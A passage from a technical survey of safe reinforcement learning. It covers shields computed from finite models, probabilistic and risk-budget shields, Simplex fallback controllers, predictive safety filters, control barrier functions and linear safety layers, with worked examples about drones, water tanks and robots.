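The states that remain after the backward search form the winning region, which is the safe set for this model. From each of these states, at least one action keeps the system in the region whatever the opponent does. The shield permits only such actions, either by masking all others or by replacing them. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second.

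### What the proof guarantees

The first guarantee is correctness, meaning that the system never breaks the rule and the agent always has at least one permitted action. It holds for any learning algorithm and any amount of exploration noise, because the proof does not depend on how the agent chooses actions. The proof does assume that the system starts inside the winning region, that the shield correctly observes everything the rule and the model refer to, and that the real environment does only what the model permits.

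The construction makes that last condition unusually strict. If the tank ever does something the model excludes, the game counts as won, because the agent has to win only in environments that match the model. The shield then permits every action from that point on. An engineer who wants protection after that point has to add it separately.

The second guarantee is minimum interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action would create a chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. The interference is minimal only for the given model. If the real pump never delivers more than 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 96 litres is harmless, but the shield still forbids it because the model allows for 2 litres a second.

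### Allowing a small risk

An absolute shield is of little use when every action has a tiny chance of ending in disaster. A drone in gusty wind can never be quite sure of missing a building, so the shield might keep it on the ground. A probabilistic shield replaces the imagined opponent with probabilities. Let $x_h(s)$ be the least achievable probability of reaching a bad state within $h$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in every bad state. In all others, $x_0(s)=0$ and

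$$x_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{h-1}(s')$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$. The shield allows an action if the sum for that action is at most $\varepsilon$, that is, if the agent could still keep the risk within $\varepsilon$ by acting as safely as possible afterwards.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how $\varepsilon$ affects a simulated delivery drone that the wind pushes off course on 5% of moves, with a horizon of 20 steps. With $\varepsilon=0$, the drone learned to fly all the way round a building. With $\varepsilon$ at 3% or 5%, it flew between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than a drone without a shield. The lower $\varepsilon$ was, the fewer violations occurred in training.

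The horizon has to be finite because any risk that recurs forever will eventually cause a failure. But a short horizon hides risks that come later. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied it in several simulated tasks with $\varepsilon$ at 5%. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well that may drag it in. These are the chances that a run of the trained policy ended in a violation:

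| Horizon in steps | Crossroads | Gravity | Reward in gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Every horizon up to 75 steps let the agent take the dangerous road. In gravity, the agent became steadily safer as the horizon grew longer, but it lost nearly all its reward.

### Keeping the total risk within a limit

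Even with a long horizon and a perfect model, risks that are each within $\varepsilon$ can add up to more than $\varepsilon$. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example whose numbers fit a drone flying a route with three legs. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a shortcut with a 10% risk of crashing or a detour with no risk. The last leg has an unavoidable 10% risk. The limit is 20%.

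On the first leg, the shield allows the shortcut because a drone that took it and then flew as safely as possible would crash with probability $0.1+0.9\times0.1=19\%$. If the drone survives, the same calculation applies on the second leg, so the shield allows that shortcut too. A drone that takes both crashes with probability $1-0.9^3=27.1\%$. With ten optional shortcuts instead of two, that probability would be 69%.

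A permissive policy, an older idea from formal verification, takes past risks into account. It would allow the second shortcut only if the drone had taken the detour on the first leg. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends ignoring past risks, on the grounds that permissive policies are hard to compute, tend to be conservative, and restrict an agent because of dangers it has already escaped. That is reasonable for a single drone in mid-air, since a danger it has survived does not make the rest of the flight riskier. But if an operator sends out a thousand drones with a 20% limit on the risk of loss per trip, ignoring past risks would mean losing about 271 drones instead of 200.

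Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the limit for the whole trip by adding a risk budget $q$ to the state. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget $q(s')$ to every state that may follow, subject to

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q$$

Each state's risk budget must be at least the lowest crash probability achievable from that state, so a crash state always has a budget of 1. The average budget never rises during the trip, so the probability of a crash cannot exceed the starting budget.

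The drone starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, its budget $q$ for the second leg must satisfy $0.1\times1+0.9\,q\le0.2$, so $q$ is at most 0.111. The second shortcut requires 0.19, so the drone must then either take the detour or choose at random, with at most a 12% chance of taking the shortcut. If it takes the detour first, it still has a budget of 0.2 and may take the second shortcut.

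The proof needs an upper bound on the least achievable risk. The usual iterative calculation approaches that risk from below, so stopping early would give an unsafe underestimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that also gives upper bounds. In their simulations, the shielded agent stayed within its risk limit throughout training on every task. The largest task was a version of Pacman with over 100,000 states and a 1% limit on the chance of being caught by the ghost.

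The agent has to declare its budgets in advance. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that only watches actions cannot do as well. For any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no such shield can both keep every agent within the limit and avoid interfering with any safe agent. For example, a machine might start in mode A or mode B with equal probability, and in each mode one action is harmless and another certainly destroys the machine. If the limit is 50%, an agent that destroys the machine in only one mode is within the limit, but an agent that destroys it in both modes exceeds the limit. When the agent chooses the destructive action in mode A, the shield cannot tell what the agent would have done in mode B, so it cannot tell whether the agent is within the limit. A budget solves this problem because the agent must commit to its plan for both modes before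 the machine starts.

Without such a commitment, the shield has to assume how the agent would have acted in the runs it does not observe. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible, so here it permits both destructive actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible, so it forbids both. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, pessimistic shields permitted no more than absolute ones, and optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

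Heck and colleagues also propose a shield that becomes more permissive with use. At first it permits only the safest actions. After each run, the computer adds each action the agent requested to the permitted list if the total risk would stay within the limit. In the example, the first destructive action the agent requests is added to the list, and the other can then never be added. The list must not change during a run. Otherwise, the shield would accept the destructive request whether the machine started in mode A or mode B, and the machine would always be destroyed. This shield kept its guarantee and was much more permissive than the other safe shields in the comparison, but it can need a very large record of past requests.

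### When the model is wrong

All these proofs establish safety only within the model. If the tank's pump delivers 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. Probabilistic shields are also vulnerable to small errors in their probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate from data.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace each estimated probability with an interval. They work with offline learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything out. If an action occurs $N$ times in the records, the true probability of each outcome lies within

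$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the estimate, except with probability $\delta$. For 90% confidence in a model with 1,000 possible transitions, $\delta$ must be 0.0001. After 100 observations, the margin is 22 percentage points, so an estimated 5% chance of slipping could really be 27%. After 10,000 observations, the margin is 2.2 points. The computer then calculates the shield with the most dangerous probabilities that the intervals allow. If all the intervals contain the true values, each permitted action really is within $\varepsilon$, although past risks can still add up as they did for the drone.

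Galesloot and colleagues combined this shield with two algorithms that improve cautiously on an existing policy, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four simulated tasks. The shield helped most when data was scarce and made little difference when data was plentiful. In Pacman, though, the worst 1% of runs with the shield scored better than the average run without it at every dataset size. Another task used randomly generated environments in which many actions could lead to a trap. On that task, shielded policies learned from small datasets still had a slightly negative average score, which shows that they sometimes entered unsafe states.

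*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) combines such intervals with the risk budget, so that with 95% confidence the total risk of a run stays within its limit. The method first samples every action in every state from a simulator, up to 20,000 times, so it isn't offline. In tests on variants of three tasks, these shields stayed within the limit, while shields built from plain estimates often exceeded it when samples were few. Each evaluation used only 15 runs, too few to confirm a limit of a few percent, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests are. With few samples, the agents also earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

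Intervals do not help with events missing from the model. If a valve jams once in a million openings, even a large dataset may not include a jam. Galesloot and colleagues assume that engineers know which transitions are possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume either this knowledge or a known minimum probability for every possible transition, so that enough samples would reveal them all.

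Brorholt and colleagues (August 2026) build shields without a dataset or a simulator that can start from any chosen state. Their agent starts with only a list of possible transitions, and their method re-estimates the transition probabilities and rebuilds the shield every 1,000 runs. On most of their five tasks, the agent caused about as many violations in training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. The trained policies were unsafe in 0.0% of runs on the crossroads task and 3.9% on the gravity task, compared with 40.1% and 99.2% without a shield.

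That success depends on letting the agent pick an action at random from the full list on 5% of steps, without the shield checking it. Otherwise, the shield can block harmless actions because nobody has tried them, and they then stay untried. In two of the tasks, agents that had to explore within the shield missed better routes. But over 100 steps, the chance of at least one unchecked action is over 99%. That risk is reasonable in a simulator, but in a plant where one wrong action can injure someone, it defeats the purpose of the shield.

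Caution about the unknown can also make an agent less safe. In one task, an aircraft had to avoid another that changed height at random. The agent settled early on a mediocre route and flew it so often that the intervals there became narrow. This made the route look safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. The trained policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the 5% threshold.

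A shield can also work without an explicit model. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned safety critic to apply a risk budget. Its formal guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, so the engineer has to show that the critic is accurate instead of getting a model right. The theory covers only deterministic environments.

### When sensors cannot tell states apart

A shield can apply its rule only to what it observes. In a test on the submarine game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues gave the agent only the picture on the screen, but the shield read the oxygen supply, the depth and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A shield on a real submarine would need reliable measurements of all three.

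If a gauge has a known maximum error, the shield can allow for it. Suppose the water tank's gauge may be wrong by 2 litres in either direction. A reading of 92 could then mean that the tank holds 94 litres, so the shield may permit opening only up to a reading of 91 and closing only from a reading of 6. In general, the shield may permit an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the readings. Sometimes no action is. For example, if two corridors look the same, and a robot must turn left in one and right in the other, neither turn is safe in both.

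A record of earlier readings can narrow the possibilities, but the computer then has to work with sets of possible states, and twenty states already form over a million sets. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computing policies under such partial observation is hard and sometimes provably impossible, but researchers have built conservative shields for non-trivial examples by permitting only some of the safe actions. The less strict method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) includes the sensor noise in the model and gives each action a probability of being safe instead of a yes or no. This avoids the deadlock in the corridor, but it reduces the risk without eliminating it.

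### When the model grows too large

The time to compute a basic shield grows linearly with the number of states, but each additional moving object multiplies that number. A drone on a 9-by-9 grid has 81 possible positions. With one other aircraft there are 6,561 combinations, and with three others there are about 43 million. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more.

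The usual remedy is to leave out of the model everything that does not affect safety. In Pacman, a hundred coins would multiply the number of states by $2^{100}$, but the shield can ignore them. For a simulated car, Alshiekh and colleagues used a shield whose only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield took two seconds to compute, and the car never crashed in training, while a car without a shield was still crashing at the end. However, a shield built from such a coarse model must treat different situations alike, so it may block actions that are harmless in some of them.

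Another remedy is to compute the shield while the system is running, looking only a few steps ahead. With a horizon of 20 steps, a drone that moves at most one cell per step in any direction can reach no more than 1,681 cells, however large the city is. However, the computation must finish before each decision, and other aircraft still multiply the number of states.

### When no action is safe enough

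A safe action always exists inside the winning region of an absolute shield, but a probabilistic shield with a fixed $\varepsilon$ doesn't guarantee one, even if its model is perfect. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 20% and an action leads with probability 0.2 to a narrow street where the least achievable risk is 50%, and otherwise to complete safety. The shield permits the action because its risk is only 0.2 × 50% = 10%. If the drone then enters the street, every available action has a risk above $\varepsilon$.

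A risk budget avoids this dead end because the drone must set aside a budget of at least 0.5 for the street before taking the action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) prove that every permitted run has at least one permitted continuation. But if even the safest policy exceeds the limit from the start, the operator has to accept more risk or cancel the task.

A shield with a fixed $\varepsilon$ needs a fallback for states where no action meets that limit. Galesloot et al. and Brorholt et al. both permit the safest action and any others that are nearly as safe. This keeps the system running, but $\varepsilon$ no longer limits the risk in those states. In the aircraft task, the shield used this fallback most of the time, which helps explain how the trained policy could exceed the 5% threshold. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also suggests a fixed emergency action, such as braking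 or landing, but a drone over a river cannot land safely.

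## Safety proofs for backup controllers and minimal corrections in continuous control

A shield computed from a finite model needs a list of states, but a robot's position and speed can take any value in a range. For such machines, engineers usually derive safety proofs from the equations of motion. They either give control to a simple controller they can analyse, or change the agent's action by the smallest amount that keeps the machine safe.

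### Handing over to a fallback controller

The oldest of these designs is the Simplex architecture, in which a trusted fallback controller can take over from a more capable but unverified one. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) presented it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a way for factories to upgrade their control software without stopping production. In their demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members inserted bugs into the control program. They reported that the bugs could not make the control worse.

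A learning agent can take the place of the unverified program. Before each of the agent's actions takes effect, a monitor predicts the resulting state. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor allows the action. If not, the fallback controller acts instead.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 m/s and its fallback controller brakes at 2 m/s². Stopping from speed $v$ with braking $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, which is 1 m here. Each approved action lasts 0.1 seconds, during which the robot travels another 0.2 m at constant speed. The monitor must therefore block any action that keeps the speed constant when less than 1.2 m remains. If it approved one at 1 m, braking would begin with only 0.8 m left, and the robot would hit the wall at about 0.9 m/s.

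The threshold depends on the proposed action. Accelerating at 1 m/s² requires 1.31 m, because the robot travels further during the step and is faster at the end of it. Any further delay also raises the threshold. Sha and colleagues proved that a group of three computers that vote on which one leads replaces a faulty leader within two sampling periods of a detectable fault. With a period of 0.1 seconds, the robot could travel another 0.4 m in that time, which would raise the threshold for constant speed from 1.2 m to 1.6 m.

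*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains why a correct monitor is enough to keep a robot in the safe set. Suppose the robot is in the set now. If the monitor approves the agent's action, it has checked that the next state is also in the set. If the monitor rejects the action, the fallback controller acts instead, and from any state in the set it leads to another state in the set. The same argument applies at every later step.

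Like the proof for an absolute shield, this one holds for any agent and any amount of exploration noise, provided that the robot starts in the safe set and that the sensors and the model, including its assumed braking rate, are accurate. If a wet floor reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 1.33 m to stop instead of 1 m, and a threshold of 1.2 m is no longer enough.

### Rapid switching near the threshold

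A robot driving toward a wall crosses the threshold once, but one following a cart can stay near the threshold for minutes. Suppose the robot and the cart are both moving at 2 m/s, 1.25 m apart, and the cart could stop instantly at any moment. The monitor then allows any acceleration up to 0.47 m/s². If the agent's mean action is zero and its exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², about one in six sampled actions exceeds that limit.

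After such a draw, the fallback controller brakes hard for one step and the robot slows to 1.8 m/s. The monitor then detects enough room and returns control to the agent. The agent speeds up to keep pace with the cart, and another unlucky draw soon triggers the brakes. With the noise off, the agent would hold its speed and the monitor would approve every action. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, or chatter, can wear out actuators and make a vehicle unpleasant to ride in.

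A safety margin does not stop the chattering. If the monitor adds 0.1 m to every required distance, the robot chatters at a gap of 1.35 m instead. The margin still allows for errors in the model and the sensors, but a wide one makes the fallback controller act when there is no danger. Hobbs and colleagues describe this problem in the F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over from a human pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find an acceptable margin, engineers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

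Hysteresis reduces chatter by making the condition for returning control to the agent stricter than the condition for taking it away. The robot's fallback controller might keep braking until the gap is 0.6 m larger than the robot needs at its current speed. The robot has 0.27 m to spare after one step of braking and 0.71 m after three, when it is moving at 1.4 m/s and the agent gets control back. The robot brakes less often under this rule but loses more speed each time.

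Extra hysteresis is not always necessary. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a delivery robot whose fallback controller steers it back to its path. The agent regains control only inside a small region around the path, from which the fallback controller provably converges. Making that region up to 20% stricter had no systematic effect in simulation. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the safe set, which extends well beyond that region.

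### Safe sets from formulas and from simulation

For the robot and the wall, the safe set is what engineers call explicit, because a formula describes it: the distance must be at least $v^2/4$. For more complicated machines, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that the fallback controller steadily reduces, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. If every state where this quantity is below some level is within the machine's limits, those states form a safe set, because the fallback controller never increases the quantity. But this set can be much smaller than the largest possible safe set, and the fallback controller then takes over earlier than it has to.

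A monitor can instead simulate each proposed action, followed by the fallback controller, before approving it. For a robot moving at 2 m/s, 1.25 m from a wall, the monitor might simulate accelerating at 1 m/s² for one step and then braking fully. The robot would need 6 cm more than the available distance to stop, so the monitor rejects the action. If the robot holds its speed for that step instead, it stops 5 cm short of the wall, and the monitor approves. The engineer doesn't have to describe the whole safe set in advance, only to supply a fallback controller and a small set of states in which the machine can remain safely, such as standing still clear of the wall.

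The F-16 system works this way. Its computer predicts the path the aircraft would take in a fixed manoeuvre, rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5g. When that path comes too close to the terrain, the computer flies the manoeuvre. In May 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, pulling the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

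Simulation also adapts easily to new conditions. If the floor is wet, the engineer changes one braking figure, whereas an explicit safe set may have to be recalculated. But small errors can grow over a long simulated run, and the monitor normally checks the run only at separate moments. At 2 m/s, checking every 0.1 seconds of simulated time leaves 20 cm between checked positions, so the monitor could miss a thin pole. A strict proof must either bound what happens between checks or add a margin that covers it.

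### Keeping a backup plan

Simplex replaces the whole action, even when a small change would be enough. If an agent moving at 2 m/s, 1.25 m from the wall, proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², Simplex applies full braking. A predictive safety filter would reduce the acceleration to 0.47 m/s², the largest value that still leaves room to stop.

To find this value, the filter plans a whole sequence of actions $u_0, u_1, \ldots, u_{N-1}$ at every step:

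$$\min_{u_0,\ldots,u_{N-1}}\|u_0-u_{\text{agent}}\|^2$$

The planned states must all be within the limits, and the last one must be in a set of states where the machine can safely remain. The filter executes only $u_0$ and then plans again. It plans the remaining actions to prove that the machine can still safely reach that set after $u_0$.

If the model is exact and a plan exists at the start, a plan exists at every later step. For example, the robot's plan might be to accelerate slightly, brake for eleven steps and then stand still. After the first action, the rest of that plan, with one more step of standing still at the end, is a valid new plan, which the filter can use if it doesn't find a better one.

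The same argument holds even if the planner is unreliable. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if the planner fails to find a safe plan, the machine can follow the last one that passed the check. Engineers can therefore use a neural network to propose plans, as long as a trusted program checks them. The machine can also fall back on the last safe plan when an optimiser runs out of time.

Disturbances weaken the guarantee. If the floor slopes towards the wall and the model leaves out the slope, the old plan may end in a collision. The filter then has to plan with tighter limits that allow for the largest drift the disturbance could cause, and the safety proof has to establish that each old plan still leads to a valid new one despite that drift.

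### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes a small correction without planning a whole sequence. It assigns each state a number $h$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the robot, $h$ can be the distance that would be left after an emergency stop:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{4}$$

where $d$ is the distance to the wall. The filter then looks for the safe command closest to the agent's. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form of this problem. With $f(x)+g(x)u$ for the rate at which the state $x$ changes under command $u$, it is

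$$\min_u\|u-u_{\text{agent}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ge-\alpha h(x)$$

The left side of the constraint is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The constraint lets $h$ fall, but the closer $h$ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. As a result, $h$ is always at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never becomes negative if it starts positive. Some papers use the opposite sign convention, in which a state is safe when $h$ is zero or negative and the rate of change must be at most $-\alpha h$.

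The robot's command $u$ is its acceleration, so $h$ changes at a rate of $-v-vu/2$ and the constraint becomes $u\le-2+2\alpha h/v$. If the motor can accelerate at no more than 1 m/s², these are the highest accelerations, in m/s², that the filter permits at a speed of 2 m/s:

| Distance to wall | $\alpha=1$ per second | $\alpha=2$ per second | $\alpha=5$ per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
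| 3 m | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 m | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.4 m | −1.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 1 m | −2 | −2 | −2 |

If the agent keeps requesting a constant speed, the filter starts to slow the robot at 3 m with the lowest $\alpha$ and at 1.4 m with the highest. A low $\alpha$ gives gentle corrections but changes many harmless actions. Raising it gives the agent more freedom but makes the filter brake harder at the end.

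The constraint is linear in $u$ and the objective is quadratic, so the filter solves a quadratic program, which computers can do quickly. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) states the main theorem, which is that a valid barrier function guarantees that the system stays in the safe set. The proof requires that $h$ is smooth enough, the model is exact, and the machine can satisfy the constraint in every safe state.

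That last condition is easy to get wrong. In the example, full braking keeps $h$ constant, so there is always a solution. But if the engineer had assumed braking of 3 m/s² for a robot that can brake at only 2 m/s², the filter would have no solution near the wall. A simpler choice, $h=d$, fails because its rate of change is $-v$, which doesn't contain $u$, so the filter cannot change that rate by adjusting $u$. Higher-order barrier functions were developed for such cases. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend a backup controller for when the quadratic program has no solution.

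The theorem assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a computer updates it at intervals. Suppose $\alpha$ is 20 per second and the robot is 1.15 m from the wall at 2 m/s. The filter permits an acceleration of 1 m/s². After holding that command for 0.1 seconds, the robot is 0.945 m from the wall at 2.1 m/s and needs 1.10 m to stop. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) avoids this problem for linear systems by using a single setting between 0 and 1 to limit the share of $h$ that the system may lose per step. At 0.1, the system must keep at least 90% of $h$, while at 1 the filter intervenes only when the next state would leave the safe set.

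Researchers disagree on whether barrier functions prevent chatter. Hobbs and colleagues argue that they do, because the correction starts small and grows smoothly. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as a weakness, because small fluctuations in the state can turn the constraint on and off. The amount of chatter depends on $\alpha$ and on the sensors. At 2 m/s, an error of 2 cm in the measured distance changes the robot's permitted acceleration by 0.1 m/s² if $\alpha$ is 5, and by 1 m/s² if $\alpha$ is 50. A low $\alpha$ therefore gives much smoother control than Simplex, but a high $\alpha$ can make the control jerky again.

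A barrier function also does not guarantee that the robot completes its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies how such a filter can create resting points that the original controller did not have. Suppose a robot that controls its velocity directly is heading for a charger behind a round pillar. When it reaches the pillar, the safe command closest to "straight ahead" is to stop, so it stays there indefinitely. Exploration noise could push it to one side and free it, so the robot might succeed throughout training and get stuck only after the operator switches off the noise.

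### The linear safety layer

A barrier function requires equations for the machine. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, replace them with a simple learned model. Their method predicts a safety signal, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit $C$. If the signal is $c$ now, the prediction for the next step is

$$c'\approx c+g(s)^{\top}a$$

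where $a$ is the action and $g(s)$ gives the sensitivity of the signal to each part of the action in state $s$. A neural network learns these sensitivities before the agent starts training. Dalal and colleagues used 1,000 runs of random actions per task as data, but logs from an old controller would also do.

The safety layer then moves the agent's action to the nearest one whose prediction is within the limit. If only one limit matters at a time, there is an exact formula:

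$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ \frac{c+g^{\top}a-C}{g^{\top}g}\right),\qquad a^*=a-\lambda g$$

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1, the sensitivity is (0.5, 0) and the agent proposes the action (1, 0.3). The predicted signal is $0.8+0.5\times1=1.3$, which is 0.3 above the limit. Dividing 0.3 by $g^{\top}g=0.25$ gives $\lambda=1.2$. The layer subtracts 1.2 × (0.5, 0) from the action and executes (0.4, 0.3), which brings the predicted signal down to 1. The second part of the action has no effect on the signal, so the layer does not change it.

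Dalal and colleagues prove that this formula gives the smallest correction under the linear model, but not that the machine stays within its limits. If the true sensitivity is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the corrected action raises the signal to 1.04. Krasowski and colleagues therefore classify the method as probabilistic rather than provably safe.

The proof also assumes that a solution exists and that at most one limit requires a correction. If the signal in the example were already 1.8, the formula would give −1.6 for the first part of the action. A motor that accepts only values from −1 to 1 could not deliver that, and even at −1 the predicted signal would be 1.3. If a robot nears a corner and the signals for both walls are too high, the formula corrects for only one of them. Dalal and colleagues suggest using the distance to the nearer wall as a single signal, but say that corners caused no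 trouble in their simulations.

A more basic weakness is that the layer checks only one step ahead. If it only kept the braking robot's next distance above zero, it would let the robot hold a constant speed until it was 0.2 m from the wall, a metre too late. Dalal and colleagues intend the method for systems that can correct a problem within one or a few steps, and they set their limits slightly early to allow for inertia. At 2 m/s, this robot would need a limit about 1 m from the wall, which would be far too cautious at low speed.

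Quint, Wirka and Scott, in *Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints*, use a nonlinear model instead of a linear one and report more accurate predictions. In some simulated tasks, agents with the nonlinear layer did better than agents with the linear layer, which learned only overcautious policies. More accurate predictions reduce the risk of violations but do not prove that none will occur.

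### Disturbances and errors in the model

If engineers know the largest possible disturbance, they can build it into the proof. Suppose a slope can push the robot towards the wall with up to 0.5 m/s². In the worst case its brakes achieve only 1.5 m/s², so the barrier function becomes $h=d-v^2/3$, and the filter must satisfy the constraint for every push up to that size. The guarantee then covers slopes, gusts and worn brakes, provided their combined effect stays within 0.5 m/s². In return, the robot must allow an extra 33 cm of stopping distance at 2 m/s, even on a level floor.

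As with a shield, the proof fails if the model leaves out something that matters for safety. Experiments by Jäger and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Their robot must stay within 1 m of its path. To test the monitor, they caused faults in the main controller, such as steering in the wrong direction.

They first simulated the robot with the same simple equations they had used to compute the safe set. Predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs, and it never strayed more than 0.98 m. The physical robot has wheel slip, noisy sensors and other effects that the equations leave out. With the same one-step prediction, its largest deviation was between 5.4 and 11.4 m, depending on the path and the fallback controller. With ten steps, it still broke the limit in two of nine set-ups, by up to 11 cm. It stayed within the limit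 in all nine only with fifteen steps (0.75 seconds), when its largest deviation was 0.68 m.

The longer prediction adds a safety margin because the monitor reacts to trouble further ahead. But Jäger and colleagues chose fifteen steps by trial and error, and the original proof does not show that this is enough on another surface or at another speed. They suggest including slip and actuator delay in the calculation of the safe set, which would replace the trial and error with a proof.

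Their method does relax another assumption, that one safe set must suit all conditions. They compute a separate set for each range of path curvature, and the monitor uses only the sets for the curves just ahead. It can also choose between a slow fallback controller and a fast one. In the simplified simulation, the main controller could stray up to 0.71 m before losing control, compared with 0.60 m with only the slow fallback. The gain depends on knowing the path, because the monitor may use the wrong set when the robot's estimate of the curvature lags behind a sharp bend.

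Finding a valid $h$ in a cluttered space is one of the hardest parts of using barrier functions. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) constructs $h$ by solving Poisson's equation, which also describes the steady temperature in a heated room with cold walls. The temperature is zero at the walls and positive and smooth inside the room, much as a barrier function has to be. A computer can therefore derive the function from the shape of the free space, so an engineer does not have to invent a formula for every obstacle.

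### How the computation grows

Explicit safe sets take much longer to compute as the number of state variables rises. Jäger and colleagues needed only two variables, the robot's distance from the path and the error in its heading, but computing the safe sets for one fallback controller still took about 100 minutes on a laptop. If adding a third variable split every region into ten, and each part took as long as the original region, the calculation would take about 17 hours. Adding a fourth in the same way would increase that to about a week.

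Engineers do this work before the machine goes into use, so during operation the monitor only has to look up whether a state is in the set. On the physical robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within the 50 milliseconds available.

Simulating the fallback controller avoids the large calculation in advance but requires more computation at every step. A single simulated run takes little computation even with many state variables, but to allow for disturbances, the filter has to consider every state the machine might reach. Hobbs and colleagues describe one method that encloses all those states in a box and checks the box's corners. Computing the box takes a single simulation with twice as many variables, but the number of corners doubles with each added state variable, so ten variables give 1,024 corners and twenty give over a million.

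The size of a barrier function's quadratic program depends on the number of commands and constraints, so extra state variables add little work once $h$ is known. Finding $h$ can be as hard as computing an explicit safe set. A predictive filter doesn't need $h$, but it has to plan many actions at once: with two motors and a plan of twenty steps, it must choose 40 numbers before every action. If the machine's equations are nonlinear, the optimiser may take too long or miss a plan that exists, so the time limit matters as much as the average speed. The linear safety layer takes the least computation at run time, with one pass through a small network for each safety signal and a few multiplications, but it provides no proof that the machine will stay safe.

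## Mathematical results on learning when actions are overridden

When an override changes an action, the environment responds to a different action from the one the agent proposed. Suppose the cooling agent proposes closing its valve to 10%, the override sets it to 50%, and the step earns a reward of 0.8. The learning algorithm has to attach that reward to either the proposed action or the executed one. This choice affects whether the update is mathematically valid and whether the agent ever learns to manage without the override.

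### Four ways to record the step

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four records of such a step:

| Record | What the algorithm stores | On-policy learning | Off-policy learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 10%, reward 0.8 | Valid | Valid, for a system that keeps the override |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 10%, reward 0.8 minus a penalty | Valid, for the changed reward | Valid, for the changed reward |
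| Executed action | 50%, reward 0.8 | Biased | Valid, but gives no data on 10% |
| Both | 10% with the penalty, and 50% without it | Biased | Usable |

The proposed action suits an on-policy method because it comes from the current policy. If the agent proposes opening a valve to 10% and the override opens it to 50%, the algorithm can treat the override as part of the environment, in which choosing 10% opens the valve to 50%. Recording the executed action instead is a poor fit, because the policy may almost never choose 50%, yet that setting would enter the record every time the override acts.

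An off-policy method such as Q-learning can learn from either the executed action or the proposed one. If an override changes a proposed setting of 10% to 50%, the method can learn the effect of a 50% setting from the executed action, or the value of requesting 10% while the override is on from the proposed action. Which works better in practice has to be tested by experiment.

### How an agent comes to need the override

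In a simple example, an agent faces a single choice among an unsafe action, a good safe action that earns 1 and a poor safe action that earns 0. The override always replaces the unsafe action with the good one, so proposing the unsafe action also earns 1. The agent has a softmax policy and starts with a probability of one third for each action, so its initial average reward is 2/3.

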